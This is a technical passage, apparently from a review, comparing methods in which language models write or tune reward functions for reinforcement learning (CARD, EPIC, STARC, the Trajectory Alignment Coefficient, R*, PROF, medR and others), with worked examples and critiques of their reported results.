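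Comparing CARD with a version of Eureka that writes one program per round and stops after three rounds would show how much CARD's feedback contributes. If that version did equally well, it would mean that these tasks never needed 96 programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, makes this kind of comparison possible by putting existing methods into a common framework and giving them the same feedback and budget of training runs. On four sets of simulated tasks, including Meta-World, a combination of simple design choices did significantly better than the earlier methods tested.

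TPE could save more in a longer search. If each revision has a probability $q$ of failing, a search with $N$ rounds of revision needs on average

$$1+(N-1)(1-q)$$

training runs, compared with $N$ if it trains every time. With $q=0.5$, two rounds need 1.5 runs instead of 2, and ten rounds need 5.5 instead of 10. A search could also have the model write 16 programs at once, apply TPE to all of them and train only with those that pass. At the same failure rate, this would save eight runs per round. It would combine Eureka's variety with CARD's check, and the extra tokens would cost less than the training they replaced.

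The benefit also grows with the length of a training run. At the price assumed earlier, a skipped run saves 25 cents on a Meta-World task and about $2 on pushing a chair. For the robot hand that needs billions of simulation steps, one skipped run could save days. These savings assume that the programs that fail TPE are worse. If TPE rejects a good program, CARD skips one training run but may need several more to find another program as good.

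### Limits that Sun and colleagues acknowledge

Sun and colleagues say that token use grows linearly with the number of rounds, because each round adds feedback and a new program to the conversation. But if every query to the Coder includes the whole conversation, only the length of each query grows linearly, and total token use grows faster.

If the first query uses about as many tokens as Text2Reward's single query, some 1,700, then the published averages imply that each round adds roughly 3,000 tokens to the conversation. By this rough estimate, ten rounds would use about 184,000 tokens in total, 13 times as many as two rounds but less than a third of Eureka's total. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which would lower the bill.

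The other limit they name is that reward code in general needs exact state variables, which usually only a simulator supplies. They suggest using vision-language models to write rewards from images as well as text.

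## What correct ordering shows about a reward function

CARD trains a policy with a revised program only if the program ranks most stored successes above most stored failures. Sun and colleagues argue that such a ranking matches what people want, so a program that produces it is more likely to be an improvement. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- A good reward function scores successful trajectories above failed ones.
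- The stored trajectories resemble the ones that the next policy will produce.
- A reward function that ranks trajectories correctly will teach an agent the task.

All three are reasonable, but each can fail even on simple tasks.

### Scores that depend on length

The formal definition in the CARD paper discounts later rewards before dividing by the number of steps. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a success ends at step 50 and a failure lasts 500 steps. Now take a reward function that ignores the robot and pays 1 point at every step. The success scores

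$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=0}^{49}0.99^{t}\approx 0.79,$$

while the failure scores 0.20, so the program passes. But if episodes end on success, this reward pays the agent to avoid finishing. A constant penalty of 1 point per step fails the test, although it gives the agent a reason to finish as quickly as possible.

These figures come from putting a constant reward into the CARD paper's formula and don't appear in the paper itself. The table compares them with the figures from two other ways of scoring the same trajectories.

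| Reward per step | Discounted average: success, failure | Undiscounted average: success, failure | Discounted total: success, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.79, 0.20 (passes) | 1, 1 (tie) | 39.5, 99.3 (fails) |
| −1 | −0.79, −0.20 (fails) | −1, −1 (tie) | −39.5, −99.3 (passes) |

Only the discounted total, which the agent maximises, gives the right answer for both rewards. The discounted average divides this total by the number of steps. With a reward of 1 per step, the total can never exceed 100, but the number of steps keeps growing. The average therefore favours short trajectories when rewards are positive and long ones when they are negative. Successful trajectories are usually short, so a program made of bonuses passes more easily than one made of penalties.

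CARD's actual script probably doesn't discount, because in the printed search on the cube task, the successful trajectory's score equals its total reward divided by its number of steps. With this scoring, either constant reward gives every trajectory the same score, so the strict condition rejects both.

The undiscounted average has a related weakness. If episodes end on success, adding a large enough constant to the reward at every step makes continuing yield more reward than finishing. The test can't detect this because the constant raises all the averages equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

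Dividing by length can therefore hide a fault. In the earlier example with six trajectories, failure D earned more in total than any of the successes. If training episodes end on success, an agent would earn more by behaving like D, and a test based on totals would correctly reject the program. If training episodes continue until time runs out, a successful robot keeps collecting reward after it succeeds, and the average is a fairer measure than the total.

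### Faults that the stored trajectories miss

A reward function can order every stored trajectory correctly and still have a loophole that none of them exploits. The drawer reward would pass the test if no stored attempt held the drawer at 95%. CARD's trajectories come from policies trained with earlier reward programs, so those policies were not trained to exploit a loophole in the new one.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with an agent that has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The paper's "Mirage" reward is identical to the true one, except that it gives a higher reward near a distant spot than at the goal.

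One of their measures is a distance from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1, based on the correlation between the total rewards that two functions give to the same episodes. On an expert's trajectories, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was less than 0.00001. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, it was 0.166. Policies trained with Mirage had an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained with the true reward.

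The mixture revealed the fault because it often took the agent past the wall and then away from the goal. Varied trajectories are therefore more useful than many similar ones. CARD collects all the trajectories in a round from one policy.

### Correct order without guidance

A success bonus makes the test easy to pass, as in CARD's door-unlocking program. A reward function that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise always passes with perfect accuracy, but this is the sparse reward the language model was supposed to improve on.

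CARD's feedback may steer the language model toward this kind of reward. On the door-unlocking task, GPT-4 added the success bonus when it revised the reward after preference feedback. The policy's success rate then rose considerably, but GPT-4 had also changed the gripper reward and removed a term for rotation, so the bonus may not have been the cause.

Ranking single trajectories also does not determine how an agent should weigh risks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, but a policy that crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so an agent would choose it over staying parked, which most people would not do.

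Partial credit would let the test run before any policy has succeeded, because some failures would rank above others. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) scores robot attempts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In simulation, a script assigns the score by counting milestones such as touching, grasping and lifting the object. But somebody has to define those milestones, which is much of the work of writing a dense reward.

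### Comparing reward functions without training

Well before language models wrote reward functions, researchers had studied how to compare them without training. They started from the fact that two functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell described the most important case in 1999, *potential-based shaping*. A designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives each state a number, and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step:

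$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for those at the start and the end. Gleave and colleagues explain that this leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, whereas any other added term can change them in some environment. The method requires a potential function but no data. When episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of zero.

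Most reward code doesn't have this form, because it rewards the robot for being near the handle, not for getting nearer. The drawer reward could use `reach` plus `opening` as its potential, added to a sparse reward for success. Holding the drawer at 95% would then lose the robot 0.029 points per step instead of earning it 2.9, so it would no longer gain by stopping there.

Potential-based shaping can change the result of CARD's test, even though it doesn't change the best policy. For example, a sparse reward of 1 for success passes on the two earlier trajectories of 50 and 500 steps, because the discounted formula gives the success 0.012 and the failure 0. Adding shaping with a potential of 10 at the start and zero on success changes the scores to about −0.19 for the success and −0.02 for the failure, so the reward fails.

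#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed their *EPIC* distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

$S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Any potential-based shaping cancels out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions (single steps from one state to the next), the distance is

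$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance limits the *regret*, the return lost under reward $R_A$ by following the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$. The regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards and $K$ is larger when the sample covers the two policies' behaviour poorly. This limit is very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no two policies can differ in return by more than 200. The formula gives a smaller number only if the distance is below 0.125, even with the best possible $K$ of 1.

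EPIC requires a sample with broad coverage and a trusted reward for comparison. If a trusted reward existed, there would be less need for a language model to write one. The success signal could serve as the trusted reward, but this sparse reward would then get a perfect score itself, because EPIC is designed to ignore the shaping that can make a reward easier to learn from.

#### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC for measuring regret against the size of the rewards, and instead compares regret with the gap between the best and worst policies, because a small loss matters more when there is little to gain. EPIC gives no general limit on regret measured this way, and it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

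STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also takes the environment's behaviour into account. One version standardises a reward as follows:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a next state that the environment could produce, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$, which can act at random. STARC then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

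In environments with finitely many states and actions, the worst-case regret lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Ordering all policies correctly therefore guarantees the right best policy, while ordering only some stored trajectories correctly does not. Even with all policies ordered correctly, the agent may not be able to find the best one.

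STARC also needs a trusted reward, as well as a simulator to sample from and an estimate of $V^{\pi}$. In a simulated arm task with continuous movements, the estimated distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, but a fixed threshold would be hard to choose.

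#### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient doesn't need a trusted reward. Muslimani and colleagues compare a person's preferences between trajectories with the order of their discounted returns:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so CARD's accuracy threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.6.

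The coefficient can also use preferences between two failures or two successes, and it doesn't divide by length. In the example with constant rewards, the coefficient is −1 when the agent is rewarded for continuing and 1 when it is penalized.

For tasks that never end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. CARD's check also compares trajectories that may have different starting states, such as different door positions. Unlike EPIC and STARC, the coefficient does not provide a bound on regret.

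| Method | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| CARD's test | None | Stored successes and failures |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Unaffected by shaping if starting states match | Preferences between varied trajectories |
| EPIC | Upper limit on regret | Trusted reward, broad sample of transitions |
| STARC | Upper and lower limits on worst-case regret | Trusted reward, simulator, value estimate for one policy |

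### Do these scores predict training results?

When a trusted reward is available, a learned reward's distance from it often predicts how good the resulting policy will be. In the task with the wall, two learned reward functions with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced policies almost as good as those trained with the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced very poor policies. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC distance and 0.856 with a comparable version of STARC. But they computed regret from optimal policies, so these correlations don't measure how easily an agent learns from each reward.

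The evidence for rankings alone is more mixed. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid. The practitioners chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Twelve ranked trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. But the grid is tiny, and the researchers picked reward functions that differed in particular ways, so other choices could be harder.

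A follow-up used a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function. Agents trained with these reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the group without the coefficient had only five people. Its average and standard error match a case in which one person's reward function always worked and the other four never did.

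*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using reward code for a racing game. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the five with the highest coefficients were used to train policies. A vision-language model supplied the preferences by comparing the trained drivers.

The team then checked whether a higher coefficient predicted which driver the model would prefer. The predictions were well above chance only when the coefficients were computed from about 100 preferences or more. The searches had collected at most 40, so the team concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. More than 100 may be needed in practice, because the preferences used to compute the coefficients came from the same 400 that the team used to check them.

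In a November 2026 study, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues came closest to testing whether offline scores can identify the best of several reasonable rewards. They studied neural networks, rather than reward code, that judge a robot's progress from video. They tested five versions of one network on three tasks with a real robot arm, giving 15 combinations. For each, they measured how well the network ranked recorded attempts and how often the robot succeeded after training with the network's rewards.

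The correlation between ranking quality and success was 0.40 ($p=0.139$). With only 15 points, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.8. Scores for telling successes from failures, which is closer to what CARD measures, had a weaker correlation with success, at 0.24.

The offline scores identified the one reward that clearly failed. On a cup-stacking task, the unmodified network scored the task as half done before the robot had moved any cup, because some cups were already stacked. Training with this reward reduced the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Among the better rewards, a higher offline score didn't reliably predict better robot performance.

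The link may be somewhat stronger for reward code than it was in the robot experiments, where training also used a human judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. That judgement probably reduced the differences between the rewards. The researchers had also used the offline scores to choose how much data to train each version on, which left few bad versions.

### A screen for bad programs

Passing an order test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good reward function. The constant penalty can fail the test and still encourage an agent to finish. A bare success bonus passes, but an agent may learn nothing from it.

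But the test can still save training runs if good programs pass more often than bad ones. Suppose 5% of candidates are good, and the test passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Then 9.5% of the programs that pass are good. A search would have to train about 23 policies instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding a good program. It would need about 55 candidates instead of 45, but writing the extra ones adds little compute.

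The test would be more reliable if it used the same discount factor and rule for ending episodes as training. It should also compare trajectories with similar starting states and include many kinds of failure, especially attempts that stop just short of success. Offline scores seem better for finding broken rewards than for ranking good ones, so it makes sense to reject only programs with clearly bad scores.

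Nobody knows how often CARD's test rejects a good program, because CARD skips training after a rejection. Training policies with a sample of the rejected programs would answer this.

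## Ranked trajectories for tuning weights and for offline data

CARD uses ranked trajectories only to accept or reject a reward program, but the same rankings also show how to change the program's constants. When nobody can run the robot, the rankings may be the only evidence for choosing between programs.

### Structure and numbers

The *structure* of a reward program is the terms it contains and how it combines them. Its *numbers* are the weights, scales and thresholds. The drawer reward has terms for reaching, opening and effort, and its numbers include the weight of 2 on `opening` and the 5 inside the `tanh`.

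A language model can work out most of a reward function's structure from the task, because opening a drawer always means reaching the handle and then pulling. The right numbers depend on things a task description rarely mentions, such as the simulator's units, the length of an episode and how often an untrained robot triggers each term. If the simulator measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, `reach` would be 0.00009 at one centimetre from the handle, giving the robot almost no guidance even though the formula looks right.

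In their racing-game study, Ma and colleagues examined 200 generated reward functions. All had terms for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track, like the expert-written reward. The team then changed only the weights, to bring each function as close as possible to the generated reward that had trained their best driver. After this tuning, the average correlation with that reward was nearly 1, so the functions had differed mostly in their weights.

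The team also retrained drivers with the tuned versions of two poor rewards. One driver improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more than the reference driver, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the reference reward. This kind of tuning requires a reward that already works, which the designer of a new task doesn't have. *R\** and ERFSL, described below, search for a reward's numerical values without one. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* does too, and it optimises these values separately from the reward's structure because searches that rely only on a language model are weak at numerical optimisation.

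### How a comparison constrains the weights

Suppose the drawer reward has only two terms, $R=w_1\,\text{reach}+w_2\,\text{opening}$, and consider four *segments*, which are short stretches of a trajectory. Each lasts ten steps.

| Segment | What happens | Total `reach` | Total `opening` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The gripper rests at the handle without pulling | 10 | 0 |
| B | The gripper pulls the drawer partly open with a loose hold | 7 | 2 |
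| C | The gripper holds the handle well and has just begun to pull | 8 | 0.5 |
| D | The gripper has knocked the drawer partly open and drifted away | 2 | 2 |

If B is better than A, then $7w_1+2w_2$ must be greater than $10w_1$, so $w_2>1.5w_1$. If C is better than D, then $w_2<4w_1$. These two comparisons narrow the ratio $w_2/w_1$ to between 1.5 and 4 without any training.

Real labels sometimes conflict, so most methods treat them as probabilities. They use the formula given earlier for learning a reward from people's choices, which researchers call the Bradley–Terry model. Here it becomes

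$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(A)-R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3w_1-2w_2}}.$$

With both weights at 1, the model gives B only a 27% chance of being preferred. Learning adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of $-\ln P$ over all labelled pairs. One gradient step of size 0.1 on this pair lowers $w_1$ to 0.78 and raises $w_2$ to 1.15, which brings B's chance to 49%.

Doubling both weights leaves every ranking unchanged but pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the labels never conflict, larger weights always fit better, so the method needs a limit on their size. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, set such a limit and treat labels from a language model as strict inequalities, like the two above.

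Comparisons can't supply a missing term, or help set the weight of a term that has the same total in every segment. In CARD's first draft for the cube task, the lifting bonus switched on only at the target height. If no stored segment reached that height, no comparison could help set the size of the bonus. Gradient steps can adjust the 5 inside the `tanh` but not a threshold in an `if` statement, because a tiny change to the threshold usually leaves every score the same.

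The formula also assumes that people prefer the segment with more total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of short segments, because labels based on total reward don't match human judgements of short segments. A person may well prefer a gripper approaching the handle from far away to one that starts beside it and moves away, although the second collects more `reach` reward.

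### R\*: critics that vote

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R**, combine an evolutionary search over structures with preference learning for the numbers:

1. The system keeps a population of reward functions, each divided into modules.
2. A language model changes existing functions, and the system also exchanges whole modules between them.
3. The language model writes several critic functions. Each critic is a program that compares two trajectory segments and picks the better one.
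4. The critics vote, and the system keeps only the labels on which enough of them agree.
5. Preference learning adjusts the parameters of the reward functions to fit these labels.

A critic can be easier to write than a reward because it doesn't need weights. It could prefer the segment with the drawer further open and, if the two are equal, the one with the gripper closer. But this rule also chooses D over C. Preference learning carries such mistakes into the weights, and fitting this label requires $w_2>4w_1$, which favours a robot that knocks the drawer open and drifts away.

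The vote is meant to prevent this. According to the lay summary of *R**, the system uses segments on which at least three of five critics agree. If every critic had to choose one of the two segments, at least three would always agree and the rule would discard nothing. The rule filters anything out only if critics can also declare a tie or abstain.

A majority vote of five critics is more reliable than a single critic if their errors are independent, even when no pairs are discarded. If each critic is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which all five agree would raise this to 99%, but only 17% of the pairs would remain. In practice, one language model writes all the critics, so they may make the same mistake. If all five reward a motionless drawer, as GPT-4's first program for the cabinet did, they will agree on the wrong label.

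Writing critics as code avoids some errors. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several small open models had to choose which of two paths through a grid spent more time at the goal. They did poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits. GPT-4.1 wrote a few lines of Python to count them and labelled all 100 test pairs correctly, though counting visits to a known square is much easier than judging a grasp. Code also takes almost no compute to run on thousands of pairs.

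The choice of loss can limit the damage from wrong labels. The usual loss, $-\ln P$, grows without limit as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, so a few bad labels can change the weights a lot. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the mean absolute error, which can't exceed 1 for any pair, as better suited to noisy labels.

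Li, Hao and colleagues tested R\* on eight robot tasks from Isaac Gym and a set of hand-manipulation tasks. Agents trained with its rewards learned faster and reached higher final success than those trained with Eureka's, and its rewards also beat human-designed ones. In the later shared-budget comparison, a version of R\* rebuilt from the paper came last of six methods. Neither result separates the effect of tuning the weights from the effect of evolving the reward's structure.

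A forerunner, *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), offers more direct evidence. It took initial reward functions from Text2Reward and compared training with fixed reward parameters to training in which the parameters were periodically updated wherever the reward's ranking of trajectories disagreed with the language model's. The updates consistently improved final performance. Some of the gain may come from changing the reward as the robot learns, which the paper likens to a curriculum.

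### Labels from a written description

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a language model makes better use of a description when it compares outcomes than when it writes a reward. In their system, EARS, two copies of Gemini 3 discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. EARS then invents trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature, and has the language model choose the better trajectory in each pair. The trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, like the drawer segments above. EARS uses these choices to set the weights, and never runs the simulator.

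On an insulin-dosing task, the researchers gave the model a very detailed description of the true objective, written by another model that had seen the objective's code. Rewards that the model wrote directly from this description scored 0.21 on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 means complete agreement, while rewards with weights fitted to the model's comparisons scored 0.84. The features in the fitted rewards also came from a more elaborate process, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

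EARS failed on a traffic task that had a less detailed description. Its score was about zero, meaning its ranking was no better than chance, while direct prompting scored 0.27. The researchers didn't train policies with any of these rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation.

### ERFSL: weights from training logs

A language model can also adjust weights by reading training results. In *ERFSL* (2025), Xie, Xu and colleagues used this approach for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles must avoid collisions, collect the data before the sensors' memory overflows, and save energy. GPT-4o writes one reward component per requirement. The system tests each component separately, and one round of feedback was enough to correct each faulty component.

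GPT-4o proposes five sets of weights that put the reward components on a similar scale, using values calculated beforehand. After training, a language model summarises the logs in words, for example that overflows remain high. GPT-4o then picks a set to start from and a change to make, such as multiplying the collision weight by five, and can combine changes from different sets. The table gives the number of search rounds needed to meet all the requirements, averaged over five repetitions.

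| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced using component values | 0.4 | – | – |
| Chosen without balancing | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

Reducing a 500-fold error by a factor of five each round would take four rounds, so 5.2 rounds is a good result. A version of Eureka needed more rounds, taking small steps and mostly raising other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty. But an error this large is easy to recognise in a log, and the experiment covers only one task. The balanced starting weights helped most, and calculating them doesn't require a trained policy.

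Every round of ERFSL tests five sets of weights. If each needs its own training run, 5.2 rounds take 26 runs. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) uses a similar loop with a fixed set of components and trains one agent in each of five rounds. R\* can adjust the numbers without a training run each time, but it depends on the critics being right. ERFSL requires training runs, but they test the weights with the actual learning algorithm.

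### PROF: choosing reward code without a simulator

In offline imitation learning, a program has to learn from recordings, with no further access to the robot or simulator. It receives a few expert trajectories and many others of unknown quality, none of them with rewards. Several members of the CARD team developed a way to write reward code for this setting, which Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, describe as follows:

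1. GPT-4o writes five reward functions from a description of the task and its variables.
2. A script gives each function a *dominance score*, which measures how clearly it places an expert trajectory above the others.
3. GPT-4o compares the highest-scoring function with the lowest-scoring one, explains the difference, suggests improvements and writes five revisions of the best function.
4. After one or two rounds of revision, the function with the highest score assigns rewards to all the recordings, and an offline learning algorithm trains a policy on them.

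Let $\tau_e$ be the expert trajectory, $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ the unlabelled ones, and $\tilde\tau_1,\dots,\tilde\tau_H$ copies of the expert trajectory with random noise added to observations and actions. The dominance score is

$$S=\frac12\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_i)\le\lambda\big]+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tilde\tau_h)<\lambda\big]\right).$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\lambda$ is the expert's total reward plus 1% of its size, which allows for recordings as good as the expert's. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies, with noise equal to 5% of the normal variation in each signal. Making the copies and scoring a function takes a few minutes.

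The 1% margin creates a loophole. Suppose a function gives 1 point at every step, and all the recordings have the same length. Every recording then gets the same total reward as the expert, which is below $\lambda$, so the function gets a perfect score of 1 even though it doesn't distinguish between the recordings. Adding a large constant to a sensible reward has a similar effect, because the real differences are then less than 1% of the total. Requiring the expert to beat the noisy copies by a margin would close this loophole.

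#### Results

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on 23 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning. The datasets cover simulated walking and running, an ant-like robot in mazes, and a robot hand. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. OTR and SEABO reward recordings for resembling the expert's. All four columns use the same learning algorithm, IQL.

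| Datasets | True rewards | OTR | SEABO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 76.9 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Mazes (6) | 63.0 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Robot hand (8) | 14.6 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

PROF does about as well as SEABO and slightly better than the true rewards. Sun and colleagues report that it improved on the true rewards by 102.3% on the robot-hand tasks. This figure is an average of percentage gains, including a 400% gain from 0.1 to 0.5. The total score rose by 29%.

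Most of PROF's lead over SEABO in walking and running tasks comes from one dataset, for a hopping robot. That dataset is also one of the few for which the researchers adjusted the range of the rewards to improve performance. They could do this because they had a simulator to test the policies in, which someone with only recordings wouldn't have.

The same applies to the number of revisions. In walking and running, the average was 76.3 without revision, 80.5 after one round, 79.9 after two and 77.8 after three. For the mazes and the robot hand, two rounds were best. The dominance score of the selected function can't fall between rounds, so in the later rounds a higher or equal score came with worse policies. Sun and colleagues suspect reward hacking. A user without a simulator would have to guess when to stop revising.

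Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the combined score on three running datasets by about 1% or less. This task was probably easy because its description already mentions a positive reward for moving forward and a negative one for moving backward.

#### When the expert isn't the best

In most of these experiments, the "expert" is the recording with the highest true return, so the researchers used the hidden reward to choose it. In one of the running datasets, this recording scores only 42 out of 100. With real recordings, somebody would have to find another way to choose a good example.

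A poor choice of example can make the score favour the wrong reward. Suppose 20 of 100 recordings are clearly better than the chosen example. The true reward ranks them higher, so it gets at most 0.9, while a reward that wrongly ranks the example first can get 1. This matters less if the task description is clear, because all the candidate rewards may then be sensible. On one running dataset, a policy trained with PROF and a different learning algorithm scored 54, although the best recording scored 45.

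### Medical treatment, where testing a policy could harm patients

*medR* designs rewards for policies that choose treatments in intensive care, using the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. These policies can't be given a final test in a simulator, as policies trained on D4RL can. Trying out a bad policy on patients could kill someone, so both the choice of reward and the evaluation of the policy have to rely on the records.

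A language model selects the most relevant measurements by majority vote over repeated answers, and clinicians check the selection. The model then writes several reward functions, each based on a potential that rises as the patient's condition becomes more normal. The reward is the change in this potential, minus a penalty for treatment. Since there is no other reward, the potential defines the goal, whereas ordinary potential-based shaping leaves the goal unchanged.

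To choose among the functions, *medR* calculates three correlations for each one, using the total reward it gives each patient. The total should rise with survival and stable organ function, fall when the measurements are out of date, and rise when the patient improves with little treatment. The system discards any function that another one matches or beats on all three, and picks the most balanced of the rest. Unlike CARD, which divides trajectories into successes and failures, *medR* can use degrees of recovery. But a patient may survive poor treatment or die despite good care, so a high correlation doesn't show that the reward identifies the right decisions.

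After training, the researchers estimate how well each policy would have done with *weighted importance sampling*. Each recorded patient counts more if the new policy would probably have made the same decisions as the clinicians:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is an estimate of the clinicians' policy. The weight $\rho_i$ is a product over time, so it can vary enormously between patients, and a few patients can determine the result. The sepsis records cover up to 72 hourly decisions. If two patients each have 72 decisions, and the new policy is 10% more likely than the clinicians to take each recorded action for the first patient and 10% less likely for the second, the first patient counts almost two million times as much.

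On this measure, the clinicians score −54.5 for sepsis and medR's policy scores −12.4, which the researchers report as a 77.3% improvement. This doesn't mean 77% more patients would survive. The rewards $G_i$ come from a function that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the evaluation. It wasn't used in training, but different language models may make the same mistakes about good treatment.

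medR's advantage over other rewards is also smaller than its advantage over clinicians. A hand-written reward based on a standard organ-failure score scores −13.1 for sepsis, with a confidence interval that overlaps medR's. For dialysis, medR scores −34.7 and a reward based only on survival scores −35.0, each with an interval more than 30 points wide. The clearest gain is on ventilators, where medR scores about −19 and the best hand-written reward scores −24.3.

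The researchers also check how often each policy agrees with the clinicians who treated surviving patients. For sepsis, where a policy chooses among 25 actions, the one trained with medR's reward agrees with the clinicians 27.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the one trained with reward code that GPT-5 wrote directly. Agreement can't show that a policy is better than the clinicians, because any improvement requires disagreeing with them somewhere. The researchers write that prospective validation and human oversight remain essential before any clinical use.

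## Fewer, shorter and shared training runs

Eureka does a full training run from scratch for every working candidate reward function. Later methods reduce the amount of training by dropping some candidates beforehand, stopping unpromising runs early, or starting new runs from the results of old ones.

### Dropping duplicates before training

If someone asks a language model for 16 drawer rewards, most will probably contain some version of `reach`, `opening` and `effort`. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* describes a system, URDP, that avoids testing the same combination of terms twice. Like CARD's check, its filter works before training, but it needs no stored trajectories. A round goes as follows:

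1. A language model writes several reward functions.
2. The system compares their components and gives each component an uncertainty score.
3. It discards functions whose components duplicate those of another function.
4. For each remaining function, a numerical search looks for the best weights, training a policy for every setting it tries.
5. The language model sees the results and revises the components.

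The uncertainty score of a component $r$ is the share of the $K$ functions that lack it:

$$U(r)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}_k(r)\ge 0.95\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_k(r)$ is the similarity in wording or in meaning, whichever is higher, between $r$ and its closest match in function $k$. If 12 of 16 functions contain `reach`, then `reach` scores 0.25. A term that appears in only one of the 16 scores 0.94.

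The score relies on the observation that language models give more consistent answers on subjects they handle well. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every draft. Removing duplicates is safer, because if two functions differ only in their weights, tuning either one should lead to the same result.

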